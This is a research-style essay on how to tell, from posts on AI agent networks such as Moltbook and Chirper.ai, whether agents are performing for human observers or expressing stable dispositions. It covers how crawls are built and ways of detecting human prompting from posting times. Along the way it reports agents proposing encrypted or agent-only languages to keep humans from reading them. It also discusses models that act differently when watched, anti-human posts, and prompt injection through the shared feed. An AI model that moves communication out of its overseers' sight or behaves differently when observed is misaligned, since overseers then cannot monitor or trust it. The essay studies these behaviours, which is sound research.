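# Telling performance for human observers from stable dispositions in the posts of AI agent networks

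## What an agent-network corpus contains and how its posts are produced

An AI agent network is a social website whose accounts are meant for AI agents rather than people. An agent here is a language model with a persona, a memory, tools, and software that lets it act repeatedly. The best-known network is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened in January 2026. Its agents write posts and comments, vote, and sort their posts into topic communities called "submolts". Human visitors may read but not post.

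In some of these posts, agents write on behalf of AI agents as a group, using phrases such as "we agents", appealing to shared interests, or describing humans as outsiders. In one widely shared post, an agent urged others to invent an encrypted language of their own. Observers disagree about what these collective-identity statements show. They may reflect a stable disposition of the underlying model, a tendency that persists when irrelevant features of the setting change. They may equally come from a prompt by the operator (the human who set up the agent), from the file that describes the agent's character, or from instructions that the network gives to all its agents. If the model's input indicates that humans are watching, a post may also be a performance for them. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to know how posts are produced and how much of that process is preserved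 in an agent-network corpus, the collected record of what the agents posted.

### Moltbook from January to October 2026

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He has said that he wrote none of the code and had an AI assistant build the site. Most datasets begin on 27 January, because some posts predate the public launch. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total number of posts rose from 429 to about 8,000 on 30 January and reached 44,411 by the end of the next day.

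On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. The site went offline, fixed the flaw and reset every agent's API key, the secret string an agent's software uses to identify itself. In early February the security firm Wiz described an exposed key in the site's code that had given full read and write access to its data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) also cites Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. Because of the breach, researchers can tell which account a post from the first days came from, but not for certain who was using that account.

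Moltbook at first could not check whether a poster was an agent. In February it added a reverse CAPTCHA, a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve within the time limit and a person usually cannot. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) dates the puzzle to 25 February, when it entered the site's instruction file. Some form of it may be older, since press accounts described it a week earlier and 60.3% of the posts from the preceding week already carry the status "verified". The check is weak because a person can write a script that passes the puzzle to a model. How many posts humans wrote or dictated remains in dispute.

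Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) shows no visible break in the daily volume of posts after the purchase. Activity had already begun to decline, for other reasons. De Marzo and colleagues count nearly 124,000 active agents a week at the launch peak and less than a tenth of that later; by early October the site had roughly 10,000 new posts a day, and only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

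On 1 October the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, 214,000 of them with a verified human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of 24,538 posts by the Brazilian magazine Exame. But ten accounts had written 52% of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, compared with 6% for the top ten during the viral phase. The subject matter had also changed. Terms to do with consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% of sampled posts to 1.1%, and references to "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion that had helped make the site famous, fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. Posts on agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. A corpus that ends in February is therefore a poor guide to what agents were posting in the summer, and vice versa.

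### The path from heartbeat to post

Most Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, open-source software that runs continuously on the operator's own computer or server. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it went by the names Clawdbot and Moltbot until 30 January 2026. The operator chooses the base model that generates the text, an external language model such as Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral or DeepSeek.

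To register an agent on Moltbook, a human operator directs it to the site's instruction file, skill.md. The agent registers with a single request to the site's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) and receives a key and a link. The operator then claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. After that, the agent can post without anyone at the keyboard.

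The first step is the heartbeat, a scheduled signal that starts a checklist of recurring tasks, by default every 30 minutes. Moltbook's skill.md contains a request to add a task to that list, which is to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it if half an hour has passed since the last visit. Before 5 February, the interval in Moltbook's file was about four hours. The operator can change the schedule, remove the task from the list, or bypass the heartbeat by using the chat window to order a post.

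The software then assembles the base model's input, partly from files on the operator's machine. The persona file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), the template for the identity file covers the agent's name, emoji and tone and whether it presents itself as an AI, while the template for USER.md covers the operator's name, pronouns, time zone and interests. Memory files contain notes from earlier sessions. The operator can write or edit any of these files, and the identity file is filled in during the agent's first conversation with the operator.

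Sources differ on whether Moltbook agents have persistent memory. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) describes the agents as keeping files that accumulate across sessions, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a minimal loop without persistent memory. OpenClaw does provide such files, but outside observers cannot see what, if anything, a given agent has stored in them about Moltbook.

The rest of the assembled text comes from Moltbook. It includes skill.md, heartbeat.md and a later file, rules.md, which limits what new agents may do. The instructions contain both procedures and encouragement, such as a line telling the agent to "be the friend who shows up". Moltbook's staff can change these instructions for every agent that follows the loop by editing one file, and Zerhoudi and colleagues trace several abrupt changes in posting to such edits.

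Next the agent reads the feed. Its software requests current posts, which the site can rank by votes, along with replies and notifications. It then adds this text to the model's input, alongside the persona and instructions. Anyone who can post can therefore get text into other agents' inputs, including text intended as commands, an attack called prompt injection. Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts that match known patterns of this attack.

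The base model now responds to everything it has received with a post, a comment, a vote or nothing at all. An operator can supply the topic beforehand or dictate the wording. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates, from posting patterns and profile disclosures, that humans steer 15 to 20% of active posters to some degree.

Last, the software uses the agent's key to send the title, body and chosen submolt to the API. Moltbook may respond with the arithmetic puzzle before it makes the post visible. A human can intervene most directly at this step, because anyone with the key can send the same request by hand, without using a model.

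This is the documented process, but a post in a corpus doesn't show whether it was produced that way. The most active persistent account in the crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far too fast for a model to have read a feed and composed each one. OpenClaw has also changed, with version 2.0 released on 30 August 2026, so posts from the same account in February and September may have come through rather different software.

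### What a crawl records and what it lacks

Researchers build their corpora by querying the same API. For each post, Gautam and colleagues' archive records the account's identifier and name, the submolt, the title and text, any link, the score from votes, the number of comments, and when the post was created and collected. Comments also carry the identifier of the comment they answer, so a reader can rebuild the thread. A separate table of agents lists each account's profile description, karma (its accumulated approval from other agents), follower counts, whether a human has claimed it, and the owner's X handle. Zerhoudi and colleagues also record the outcome of the verification puzzle and flags for spam and deletion.

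The corpus omits most of what went into the model's input. It has no column for the base model, the persona file, the memory files, the operator's prompts or any reasoning the model generated before the post. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) treats this as an advantage for its own purpose, using Moltbook as a setting in which observers cannot see the prompts that configure each agent. But it is the central difficulty in inferring dispositions from posts, because the hidden material includes most of the rival explanations.

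A crawl also has two gaps that get less notice. It does not log which posts an agent had just read, so unless a post is a reply, we can only guess what immediately prompted it. It also does not log heartbeats in which the agent posted nothing. If 100 agents read a provocative thread and one reacts, the corpus contains that reaction but no record that the other 99 read the thread.

Researchers can recover the platform instructions but not the persona file. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 dated copies of the three instruction files in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, from 30 January to 5 March. The profile description is a poor substitute for the persona file. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a description on about 63% of active agents, with a median length of 33 characters. Zerhoudi and colleagues report one on 94.1% of agents, presumably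 because they counted a different population, but these were also mostly short taglines.

Agents' descriptions seldom reveal the base model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name one, and 89.0% of those name Claude. If the 1.5% is of the 108,490 profiles in their crawl, about 1,600 accounts name a model. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) instead searched the self-introduction posts of 10,465 agents for model names. It matched 1,014 agents to Claude and 35 to GPT. Another 2,359 mentioned only OpenClaw, which is not a model, and 6,696 gave no indication of their model.

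These figures show that outsiders cannot tell which model wrote the great majority of posts. They are not enough to conclude that Claude generated nine tenths of Moltbook, because agents that name their model may differ from those that do not, a keyword search also catches agents that mention Claude for other reasons, and *Behind the Prompt* describes the typical base model as Claude or GPT.

### The Moltbook datasets compared

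Several teams have published their crawls. Two of the crawls, *The Moltbook Files* (2026) and a set compiled by Xirui Li, which *Autoreflection* (2026) analyses, stop in the site's second week. The table lists these alongside the longer collections. The corpus of De Marzo and colleagues is the largest and most recent.

| Corpus | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
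| Jiang and colleagues | 27–31 January | 44,411 | number per post only | 12,684 |
| *The Moltbook Files* | 27 January – 7 February | 232,497 | 2,202,950 | 34,905 |
| Li's dataset, in *Autoreflection* | 27 January – 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | about 39,700 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | 120,811 (post authors) |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January – 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 175,886 (post authors) |
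| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 |

The corpora differ in size because they cover different periods and because some are missing posts. Moltbook's own counter showed 1,772,183 posts on 3 March, so the 1.31 million that Zerhoudi and colleagues had by 9 March are at most three quarters of the total. Gautam and colleagues think they collected nearly all posts from March and April, but estimate that they collected fewer than a tenth of those from 9 February, the busiest day in their record. Their collection of comments is even less complete, with at least one comment archived for only 23.8% of the posts that received any. The corpus of De Marzo and colleagues is better for studying how agents reply to one another, because their crawler collected discussion threads in full, except for a small fraction of very large ones.

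Much of the text is useless for studying disposition. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) began with 2,126,738 posts up to 16 March and removed 449,161, about a fifth, by dropping channels for minting crypto tokens and submolts with almost no comments. Minting posts are short strings of code that register a token. The general submolt holds 63.4% of the posts Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, and minting posts make up 64.1% of the posts in that submolt. Gautam and colleagues found that 14.3% of the posts in their archive repeat a title the same account had already used.

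Jiang and colleagues used a language model to sort posts from the first days, before minting dominated, by topic. Its labels agreed with human annotators' on 91.9% of a sample of 381 posts. Socialising was the most common topic, at 32.4% of posts, while agents' identity, memory or consciousness accounted for 11.1%. On a separate toxicity scale, 6.7% of posts were classed as manipulative, which covers anti-human and exclusionary rhetoric but also fear appeals and demands for obedience. Neither the identity category nor the manipulative one isolates statements of collective identity, so a study of those statements needs its own labels.

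### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older network with a different design and a corpus of comparable size. It resembles X, and all its users are language-model agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyses over 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024, well before OpenClaw existed.

Each agent usually starts from a backstory, a prompt averaging 192 tokens (roughly 150 words) that sets its personality, and keeps a memory of its past posts and actions. At each time step the model receives a prompt to pick one action from a menu, rather than fetching a heartbeat file. The options are to write a post, search the web, look up trending posts or posts that mention the agent, like or dislike, reply, follow or unfollow. Hashemi and Macy hold that this procedure does not bias the agents towards any decision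 or content. That may be true of the choice between items, but every item is something a social media user would do, so the menu itself repeatedly instructs the agents to behave like social media users.

Unlike the Moltbook crawls, the dataset includes the agents' backstories, so a researcher can compare an agent's posts with the text that defined its character. The 4,805 agents with no backstory provide a comparison group, and nobody has been able to identify such a group on Moltbook. Talk of humans as a group was also common on Chirper.ai. Toxic discussion of humans was the seventh most popular topic, and the hashtags included #AIRights, #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Posts of this kind therefore predate Moltbook, its instruction files and the base models of 2026.

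## What counts as a performance for human observers and what counts as a stable disposition

The hostile talk about humans on both Chirper.ai and Moltbook may reflect a disposition that language models share. The two networks may also have given the models similar cues, perhaps including an audience of curious humans. Both explanations could be true, but commentators often treat posts as either sincere or just for show. The blogger thezvi, for example, thought in *Welcome to Moltbook* that the posts looked "imitative and performative". That phrase can mean several things, some of which are compatible with a stable disposition.

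### The causes of a post

Suppose a researcher codes every occasion on which an agent could post, setting Y to 1 if the agent makes a collective-identity statement and 0 if it writes something else or nothing. Y depends on the base model, the persona file, the memory files, the platform instructions, the feed, the audience the agent believes it has, and what the operator did on that occasion. It also depends on chance, because a model usually samples its words and can write different posts from identical input.

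These causes interact. A persona file that asks for provocative posts may have little effect until the feed offers something to be provocative about. So a post usually can't be divided into a percentage that came from the model and a percentage that came from the file. But a researcher can work out how the post would change if one cause changed and the others stayed the same.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes agents' behavior mostly to the human-written files, although it acknowledges that some operators leave the agent a lot of latitude. When the files don't specify a behavior, its most likely sources are the base model and the feed.

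"Believed audience" is shorthand for what the model's input indicates about who will read the post. The term implies nothing about consciousness. The believed audience can differ from the real one. People may read a post even though the input didn't mention them, or an operator may tell an agent that thousands are watching when nobody is.

### The audience effect

The audience effect is the difference that the believed audience makes by itself:

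audience effect = E[Y | humans believed to be watching] − E[Y | no humans believed to be watching]

Here E[Y | …] is the expected value of Y under the stated condition. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the proportion of runs in which the statement appears. The researcher must intervene to set which audience the agent believes it has, and hold all other causes fixed. Sorting existing posts by whether they mention human readers would mix the audience's influence with others, because agents that mention human readers may have read different threads or have operators who want publicity.

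Changing only the audience is difficult in practice, because the model gets its information about who is reading from the instructions and the feed. The researcher can change one sentence there, from "humans can read this forum" to "only agents can read this forum", and leave the rest alone. Deleting the sentence would be a weaker test, because a model that has learned what public forums are like may write as if humans are reading unless the text states otherwise.

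The researcher also has to specify which humans the performance is for. Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026) reprints an agent post that lists "our humans, the platform, whoever's watching the feed". One of these audiences can be absent while another is watching. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post claiming that manifestos about autonomy all appear during the operator's off-hours. If that were true, the agents would be writing them while the operator was away but the public could still read them.

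A performance for human observers is behaviour that occurs, or takes the form it does, because the agent's context indicates that humans are watching. An agent might make collective-identity statements equally often whether or not humans seem to be watching, but write more dramatic ones when they do. In that case, the researcher needs to measure a second outcome besides frequency, such as a rating of drama. An agent that drops its anti-human remarks when people can read them is also performing. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

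The formula describes rates, so for a single post it can at most help estimate how likely the agent would have been to write something similar without an audience.

### Front stage, back stage and audience design

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as a series of performances in which people control the impressions they give. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) summarises his front stage as the region the audience can see and his back stage as a region hidden from the audience, such as a room where teammates coordinate and rehearse.

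A language model has no obvious back stage. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), an experiment on observation, treats conditions that mention explicit monitoring as the front stage and conditions that describe isolation as the back stage. *Agentic Social Affordance Framework (ASAF)* (2026) defines the back stage as the computation that generates the response, which the operator can't see under any design. It also denies that the agent's presented identity is a mask over a "true self". Measuring the audience effect requires only comparing what the same model writes in the monitoring and isolation conditions, and neither text is more genuine than the other.

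Humans can read Moltbook's public threads, so agents have no privacy from them there. Some posts included requests for it, and Fortune (2026) described the alarm when agents appeared to discuss encrypted channels where people couldn't follow them. Even in such a channel, an agent would still have the other agents as an audience.

The linguist Allan Bell drew finer distinctions in his theory of audience design (1984). He had compared newsreaders who worked for two New Zealand radio stations and found that the same person pronounced the "t" between vowels differently for each station's listeners. He concluded that speakers adjust their style mainly to their audience, and he ranked listeners by how much they influence that style. Addressees, whom the speaker talks to directly, come first, followed by auditors, whom the speaker knows about and accepts but does not address; overhearers, whom the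 speaker knows about but has not accepted; and eavesdroppers, whom the speaker is unaware of.

On Moltbook, the addressees are other agents. Human visitors are closest to auditors, since they are explicitly welcome to observe. If Bell's ranking holds for language models, other agents should influence a post more than human visitors do, so an experiment should ideally vary both audiences.

### What makes a disposition stable

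A claim about a stable disposition should specify the behaviour, the circumstances in which it occurs, what has the tendency, and which changes in the setting the tendency should persist through. "This model is loyal to other AIs" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that the model makes collective-identity statements in about 12% of its replies to threads about agent memory, whatever the agent's name, the submolt or the order of posts in the feed. A disposition can be very stable even if the behaviour is rare, such as once in 50 runs.

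Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1968, when Walter Mischel pointed out in *Personality and Assessment* that measures of personality traits seldom correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. He concluded that broad traits predict behaviour poorly and that situations matter far more than trait theories had assumed. Seymour Epstein replied that any single act is an unreliable measure, and that people look much more consistent when researchers average over many occasions. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that much of what is stable about a person is a pattern of "if–then" responses. In observations at a summer camp, two children might be about equally aggressive overall, but one regularly became aggressive when peers teased him and the other when adults warned him.

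Epstein's reply is a reason not to read much into one viral post. But averaging thousands of Moltbook posts only shows how consistent an agent is on Moltbook, where the platform's instructions and human visitors are always part of the setting. Mischel and Shoda's proposal is more useful here because it lets the audience count as one of the circumstances in which a disposition appears.

### A hypothetical example

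Take two imaginary models, X and Y (the name has nothing to do with the outcome Y above). A researcher runs each of them 1,000 times with a note that humans can read the forum and 1,000 times with a note that only agents can. The runs use the same mix of feeds and persona files in both conditions. The results are as follows:

| Model | Collective-identity statements, watched | Collective-identity statements, unwatched | Audience effect |
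|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 4% | 16 percentage points |
| Y | 12% | 12% | 0 |

Model X makes the statements in 200 watched runs and 40 unwatched ones. If being watched never stops X from making a statement it would otherwise make, the statements in about 160 of the 200 watched runs, or 80%, depend on the audience. Their wording may not reveal which 160 these are.

Now suppose the gap persists with new feeds, new persona files and new wordings of the note. Then X has a stable disposition to perform, meaning that it tends to make these statements much more often when humans are watching. Its posts are both performances and evidence of how the model is inclined to behave. X does not have a tendency to make the statements 20% of the time regardless of who is watching. If the gap appeared only with the exact phrase "humans are watching" and vanished with "this page is public", the better explanation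 would be that X responds to the phrase.

Model Y seems unaffected by the audience, but the audience could be raising the rate under some persona files and lowering it equally under others, leaving the average unchanged. The 12% might also come from instructions common to all the runs, in which case Y would lose the tendency once the researcher removed them.

If agents on Moltbook generally assume that humans are watching, a crawl would show X at 20% and Y at 12%, and a reader would conclude that X is more inclined to speak for AI agents. Without watchers, Y makes such statements three times as often as X. The watched rates matter when choosing a model for a public forum, but the unwatched rates matter more when choosing one to run unattended inside a company. Pooling equal numbers of watched and unwatched runs would hide the difference, since both models would average 12%.

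### Whose disposition it is

A tendency belongs to the base model if it persists when the persona file, the memory and the operator all change. It belongs to the configured agent if it persists across days and feeds but disappears when someone replaces the agent's files. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, according to *Autoreflection*, reading different files can make two agents with identical weights diverge.

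An agent called AI-Noon, whose tasks include reminding an Indonesian family of prayer times, offered Islamic perspectives in comments on other agents' posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that this work had given it a distinct personality related to its user's, at least until its context changed. The Islamic perspective would then be a disposition of AI-Noon as configured, and other agents with the same base model need not share it.

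Operators also react to what their agents post. If an operator keeps revising the instructions to get more posts of a certain kind, a pattern that lasts for months may belong to the agent and operator together. The interview guide for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) allows for this by including questions for operators about whether they have changed how they guide their agents, and questions for agents about how their humans shape their posts and how they shape their humans' perspective.

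Which bearer of a disposition matters depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about the base model, while a moderator deciding whether to suspend an account can usually treat the agent and its operator as one.

### Role-play, genre, other agents and "as-if" sociality

An agent role-plays when it speaks as a character that its context assigns. On Moltbook, an agent called Captain Clawd talks like a pirate, and Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* assumes that the operator's prompt asked for this. If Captain Clawd would talk the same way with no humans reading, the audience effect on its pirate talk is zero.

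Role-play can still have consequences. The same essay cites the simulator theory of a writer known as Janus, according to which all AI behaviour is a form of pretence. Yet a chatbot that role-plays a helpful cook still produces a usable recipe. The essay's test is therefore whether posts have real causes and real effects. If an agent complains about a tedious cryptocurrency project, the test is whether it was really working on one and whether it would later avoid such projects if its operator let it choose. This is a good way to check whether the complaint reflects the agent's work, but it doesn't replace a test for the audience effect, because an agent might voice a true complaint only when people can read it.

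Imitation of a genre is instead cued by the kind of text the model seems to be continuing. *Best Of Moltbook* points out that language models should be unusually good at simulating Redditors, because Reddit is a major source of training data, and that on Moltbook they are also "playing themselves". Tech Brew (2026) raises the possibility that the agents are predicting what a social network full of bots would look like. Some informal evidence of how far the imitation goes comes from AgentChan, a copy of the offensive forum 4chan, where Astral Codex Ten found agents using the forum's "greentext" format correctly without being especially offensive. They seem to have picked up the form more readily than the attitude. It is hard to tell from a post whether an agent is imitating a genre or addressing an audience, because forum posts are normally written for readers.

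Agents may also perform for one another. An agent that writes "we agents" because such posts attract upvotes from other agents would presumably continue even if no humans were reading. A researcher could measure this by varying whether other agents appear to be reading while keeping the human audience fixed.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, uses "performance" in yet another sense. Holtz asks whether posting on Moltbook is "meaningfully social" or "largely an as-if performance", and examines how agents interacted during the site's first three and a half days. Of all comments, 93.5% received no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the other had replied back at any point in only about 20% of cases, compared with 30–70% on some human networks. Holtz leaves open whether this is a hollow copy of human social life or a different kind of interaction. We can't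 tell from these measures who the agents thought was watching, because agents could stage long, mutual conversations for human readers or have conversations as shallow as these in private.

### "The humans are screenshotting us"

During Moltbook's first days, an agent called eudaemon_0 wrote a post titled "The humans are screenshotting us". According to Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*, the agent complained that people were sharing agents' conversations on social media as evidence of an AI conspiracy. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the complaint led other agents to propose an "agent-only language for private communication".

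Taken literally, the definition makes this post a performance, since the agent presumably wrote about human watchers because something in its context indicated that they existed. But this makes the watchers the post's subject, not necessarily its intended audience. If Y is "complains about human watchers", the audience effect will be positive almost automatically, since an agent that believes it is unwatched has no watchers to complain about. The researcher needs an outcome that could occur in either condition, such as whether the agent treats AI agents as a group with shared interests.

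Even with a better outcome, the post has several possible explanations. eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, and Astral Codex Ten found that the agent's own operator had built the messaging app it preferred, so the theme may have come from the operator or the agent's files. Timing data in *Autoreflection* strongly suggest that software ran the account, which once posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. The data don't show who chose the subject of this post, and thezvi cautions that a human may have instructed, inspired or engineered any given viral post. Testing whether it was a performance for human observers would require rerunning the same agent with the same files and feed, changing only the indication that humans were reading.

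Some agents have addressed the question themselves. One called Carlotta welcomed Moltbook as a space for agents, "Not agents performing for humans", although humans could read every word. The post in Marginal Revolution says the opposite, that "we perform for an audience". *Best Of Moltbook* describes its author asking his own agent whether its posts were genuine. The agent answered that they were "not purely performative" but that it couldn't be certain what lay underneath. He commented that asking "just passes the buck back a level". The agent's answer has the same kinds of causes as any other output, and it also had a human audience, the operator who asked. When people are watching, a model with a large audience effect might even be more likely to deny that it is performing.

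eudaemon_0 took up a distinction that AI-Noon had introduced, between *ikhlas* (acting sincerely) and *riya* (acting for show), and suggested that a sufficiently consistent performance becomes the identity. Model X would fit that description in a way, but consistency in front of an audience is no guide to what happens without one. AI-Noon's own comment is closer to an experimental design. It said that you can't know whether your worship is sincere until you do it "where nobody sees".

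### The inference from post to disposition

A reader who sees an agent write "we agents must look after each other" may conclude that the underlying model is inclined to side with other AI agents. This naive inference depends on six premises:

1. No human wrote or prompted the post.
2. The posts that the reader has seen are representative of what the agents write.
3. The persona file, the platform instructions and the memory did not supply the content.
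4. The tendency belongs to the base model, rather than to the configured agent or to the agent together with its operator.
5. The tendency would appear without human watchers.
6. The tendency carries over to other settings.

How much of the conclusion survives depends on which premise fails. If a human dictated the post, it is not evidence of the model's inclinations. If the tendency belongs only to the configured agent, it may still be stable enough to matter to everyone who deals with that agent. If the tendency appears only when humans are watching, the base model may share model X's disposition to perform. If the tendency does not carry over to other settings, it may still reliably predict what the model will post on Moltbook next week.

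## Whether a human wrote or prompted the post

The naive inference begins by assuming that no human wrote or prompted the post. Humans can be involved in several ways, which leave the model more or less to contribute:

| Kind of post | What the human did | What the post can show about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | Wrote the text and sent it with the agent's key | Nothing |
| Ordered | Told the agent to post, and perhaps what to say | How the model carries out such an order |
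| Persona-led | Wrote a persona file that makes such posts likely, then left the agent alone | How the model plays that character |
| Unattended | Set the agent up without any relevant guidance | How the model responds to the platform's instructions and the feed |

The premise that no human wrote or prompted the post is false if a human typed the post or told the agent to make it. The premise holds if only the agent's persona led to the post, though such a post may fail the later premise about persona files. People who write about Moltbook often don't distinguish these cases. *When Agents Talk* calls the typical agent a "programmable persona" because a human chose its beliefs and topics, but that doesn't mean a human ordered any given post.

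Anyone with an agent's key can easily type a post and send it by hand. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also describes how researchers rewrote an existing post to prove that they could. Until the site closed this hole on 1 February, someone could therefore have changed the text of a post that an agent had written.

### What the post itself reveals

*Behind the Prompt* argues that an outside observer can never tell whether an individual post was autonomous or human-directed. For any post an agent wrote unattended, an operator could have privately told an agent to write about the same topic, in the same style, at about the same time, and the text, timing, votes and replies would be identical. Instructions range from "be helpful" to exact wording with a place and time, and if observers can't distinguish the two extremes, they can't distinguish the cases in between.

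This argument shows that a human could have ordered any post, but some posts are less likely to have been ordered than others. Few people would have a reason to order a bland comment at four in the morning on a thread nobody reads. The paper allows one kind of partial evidence. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a human could have written and sent an instruction, the post was probably autonomous, but a slower response could be either autonomous or prompted.

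More data of the same kind does not help identify human involvement. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) draws on about 93% of all posts from Moltbook's first 61 days, but its authors could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

Software that detects AI-written text can help identify only posts that a person typed. It would class a post as AI-written if a person told an agent to write it, or had ChatGPT compose it and then pasted it in. *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*, by GPTZero, a company that sells such a detector, classed 117 of the posts as AI-written, seven as mixed and eight as human-written. Those eight attracted about 42% of all comments in the sample, though GPTZero warns that a few busy threads can skew the comment figures. Even if the sample was random and the detector made no mistakes, eight posts out of 134 are compatible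 with a true human-written share of 3% to 11%.

### Li's timing method

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 early posts and judged their attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, objected that this treated a difficulty as a conclusion, and tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. The idea is that a heartbeat wakes an agent on a schedule, whereas a human prompts it whenever the mood strikes. The method has four steps:

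1. Take every author with at least five posts between 27 January and 10 February. Ignore comments, since an agent may write those in reaction to a mention at any time.
2. List the intervals between consecutive posts, dropping any under one second as duplicate submissions.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, which measures irregularity regardless of how often the agent posts.
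4. Class authors below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

Suppose agent A posts at 00:00, 03:00, 07:00, 11:00 and 16:00. Its intervals are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, with a mean of 4. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of intervals) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.82 hours. The coefficient of variation is 0.82 / 4 ≈ 0.20, so agent A counts as autonomous.

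Agent B posts at 00:00, 01:00, 02:00, 03:00 and 16:00. Its intervals are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, also with a mean of 4. The squared deviations add up to 108, the standard deviation is 6 hours, and the coefficient is 6 / 4 = 1.5, so Agent B counts as human-influenced. Its owner may have prompted it four times late at night and once the next afternoon. But an agent that posts every hour by itself would leave the same record if its owner closed the laptop after the 03:00 post and reopened it in the afternoon.

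Of 55,932 Moltbook authors, 9,838 had enough posts to classify. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. These percentages cover only a minority of Moltbook authors, since 82.4% were left unclassified. As a share of all authors, the human-influenced group is 9.6% and the autonomous group is 2.7%.

### Why automated agents can look irregular

The heartbeat determines when an agent wakes, but the agent may not post each time. If an agent wakes exactly on schedule and always has the same probability p of posting, its long-run coefficient is √(1 − p). The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its heartbeats, and it is about 0.89 if the agent posts on one in five, though no human is involved in either case. A process that posts at random moments, at a constant average rate, has a coefficient of exactly 1,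 and Li's median author had a coefficient of 1.08.

Two events in Li's observation period made this worse: the shutdown after the security breach and the switch from four-hourly to half-hourly visits on 5 February. The following invented agents are fully automated:

| Invented agent | Coefficient | Class under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every 4 hours, without interruption | 0 | Autonomous |
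| Posts on a random half of its heartbeats | about 0.71 | Mixed |
| Posts every 4 hours, with ten intervals on each side of a 44-hour outage | 1.48 | Human-influenced |
| Has 20 intervals of 4 hours, then 20 of 30 minutes | 0.79 | Mixed |
| Has 10 intervals of 4 hours, then 90 of 30 minutes | 1.24 | Human-influenced |

A single gap is enough to move a perfectly regular agent from one end of the scale to the other, though real agents would rarely be this regular, and the outage affects only authors who posted both before and after it. Li does not correct for either event. The method removes only intervals under a second, and the paper describes the four-hour schedule as if it applied throughout. Its robustness check moves the thresholds by 0.1, which would not reclassify either agent the table shows as human-influenced.

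An early version of Li's paper, dated 7 February, found 26.5% of authors autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced. Li attributes the change in the 12 February version to excluding comments and to a longer observation period that revealed long-term irregularity. But almost all the added days came after the heartbeat change, so some of that irregularity may come from Moltbook's new schedule. The minimum number of posts also rose from three to five, which Li doesn't list as a reason. The coefficient can't exceed 1.41 with two intervals (three posts) or 2 with four intervals (five posts), so short histories look more regular for purely arithmetical reasons.

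Results for shorter windows vary widely. In Li's analysis, the share of autonomous authors was 9.2% for 30 January to 2 February, 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February. The last window contains neither the outage nor the heartbeat change, and its share is more than twice the headline figure. But this window covers different authors and shorter histories, so 39.3% isn't a corrected estimate.

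Zerhoudi and colleagues computed the same coefficient but drew the opposite conclusion. Among the 100 most active agents still posting or commenting near the end of the team's crawl, 99 were irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. They took this as a sign of automation because more than a quarter of the intervals were shorter than a second. Software that sends batches of requests and then pauses would produce this pattern. The team pooled posts and comments, whereas Li used posts alone, so the two analyses don't contradict each other about particular accounts. But they do show that irregular timing alone can't identify a human. Regular timing is better evidence of a schedule, although, as Li acknowledges, a person can schedule prompts too.

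### Agreement with other signals

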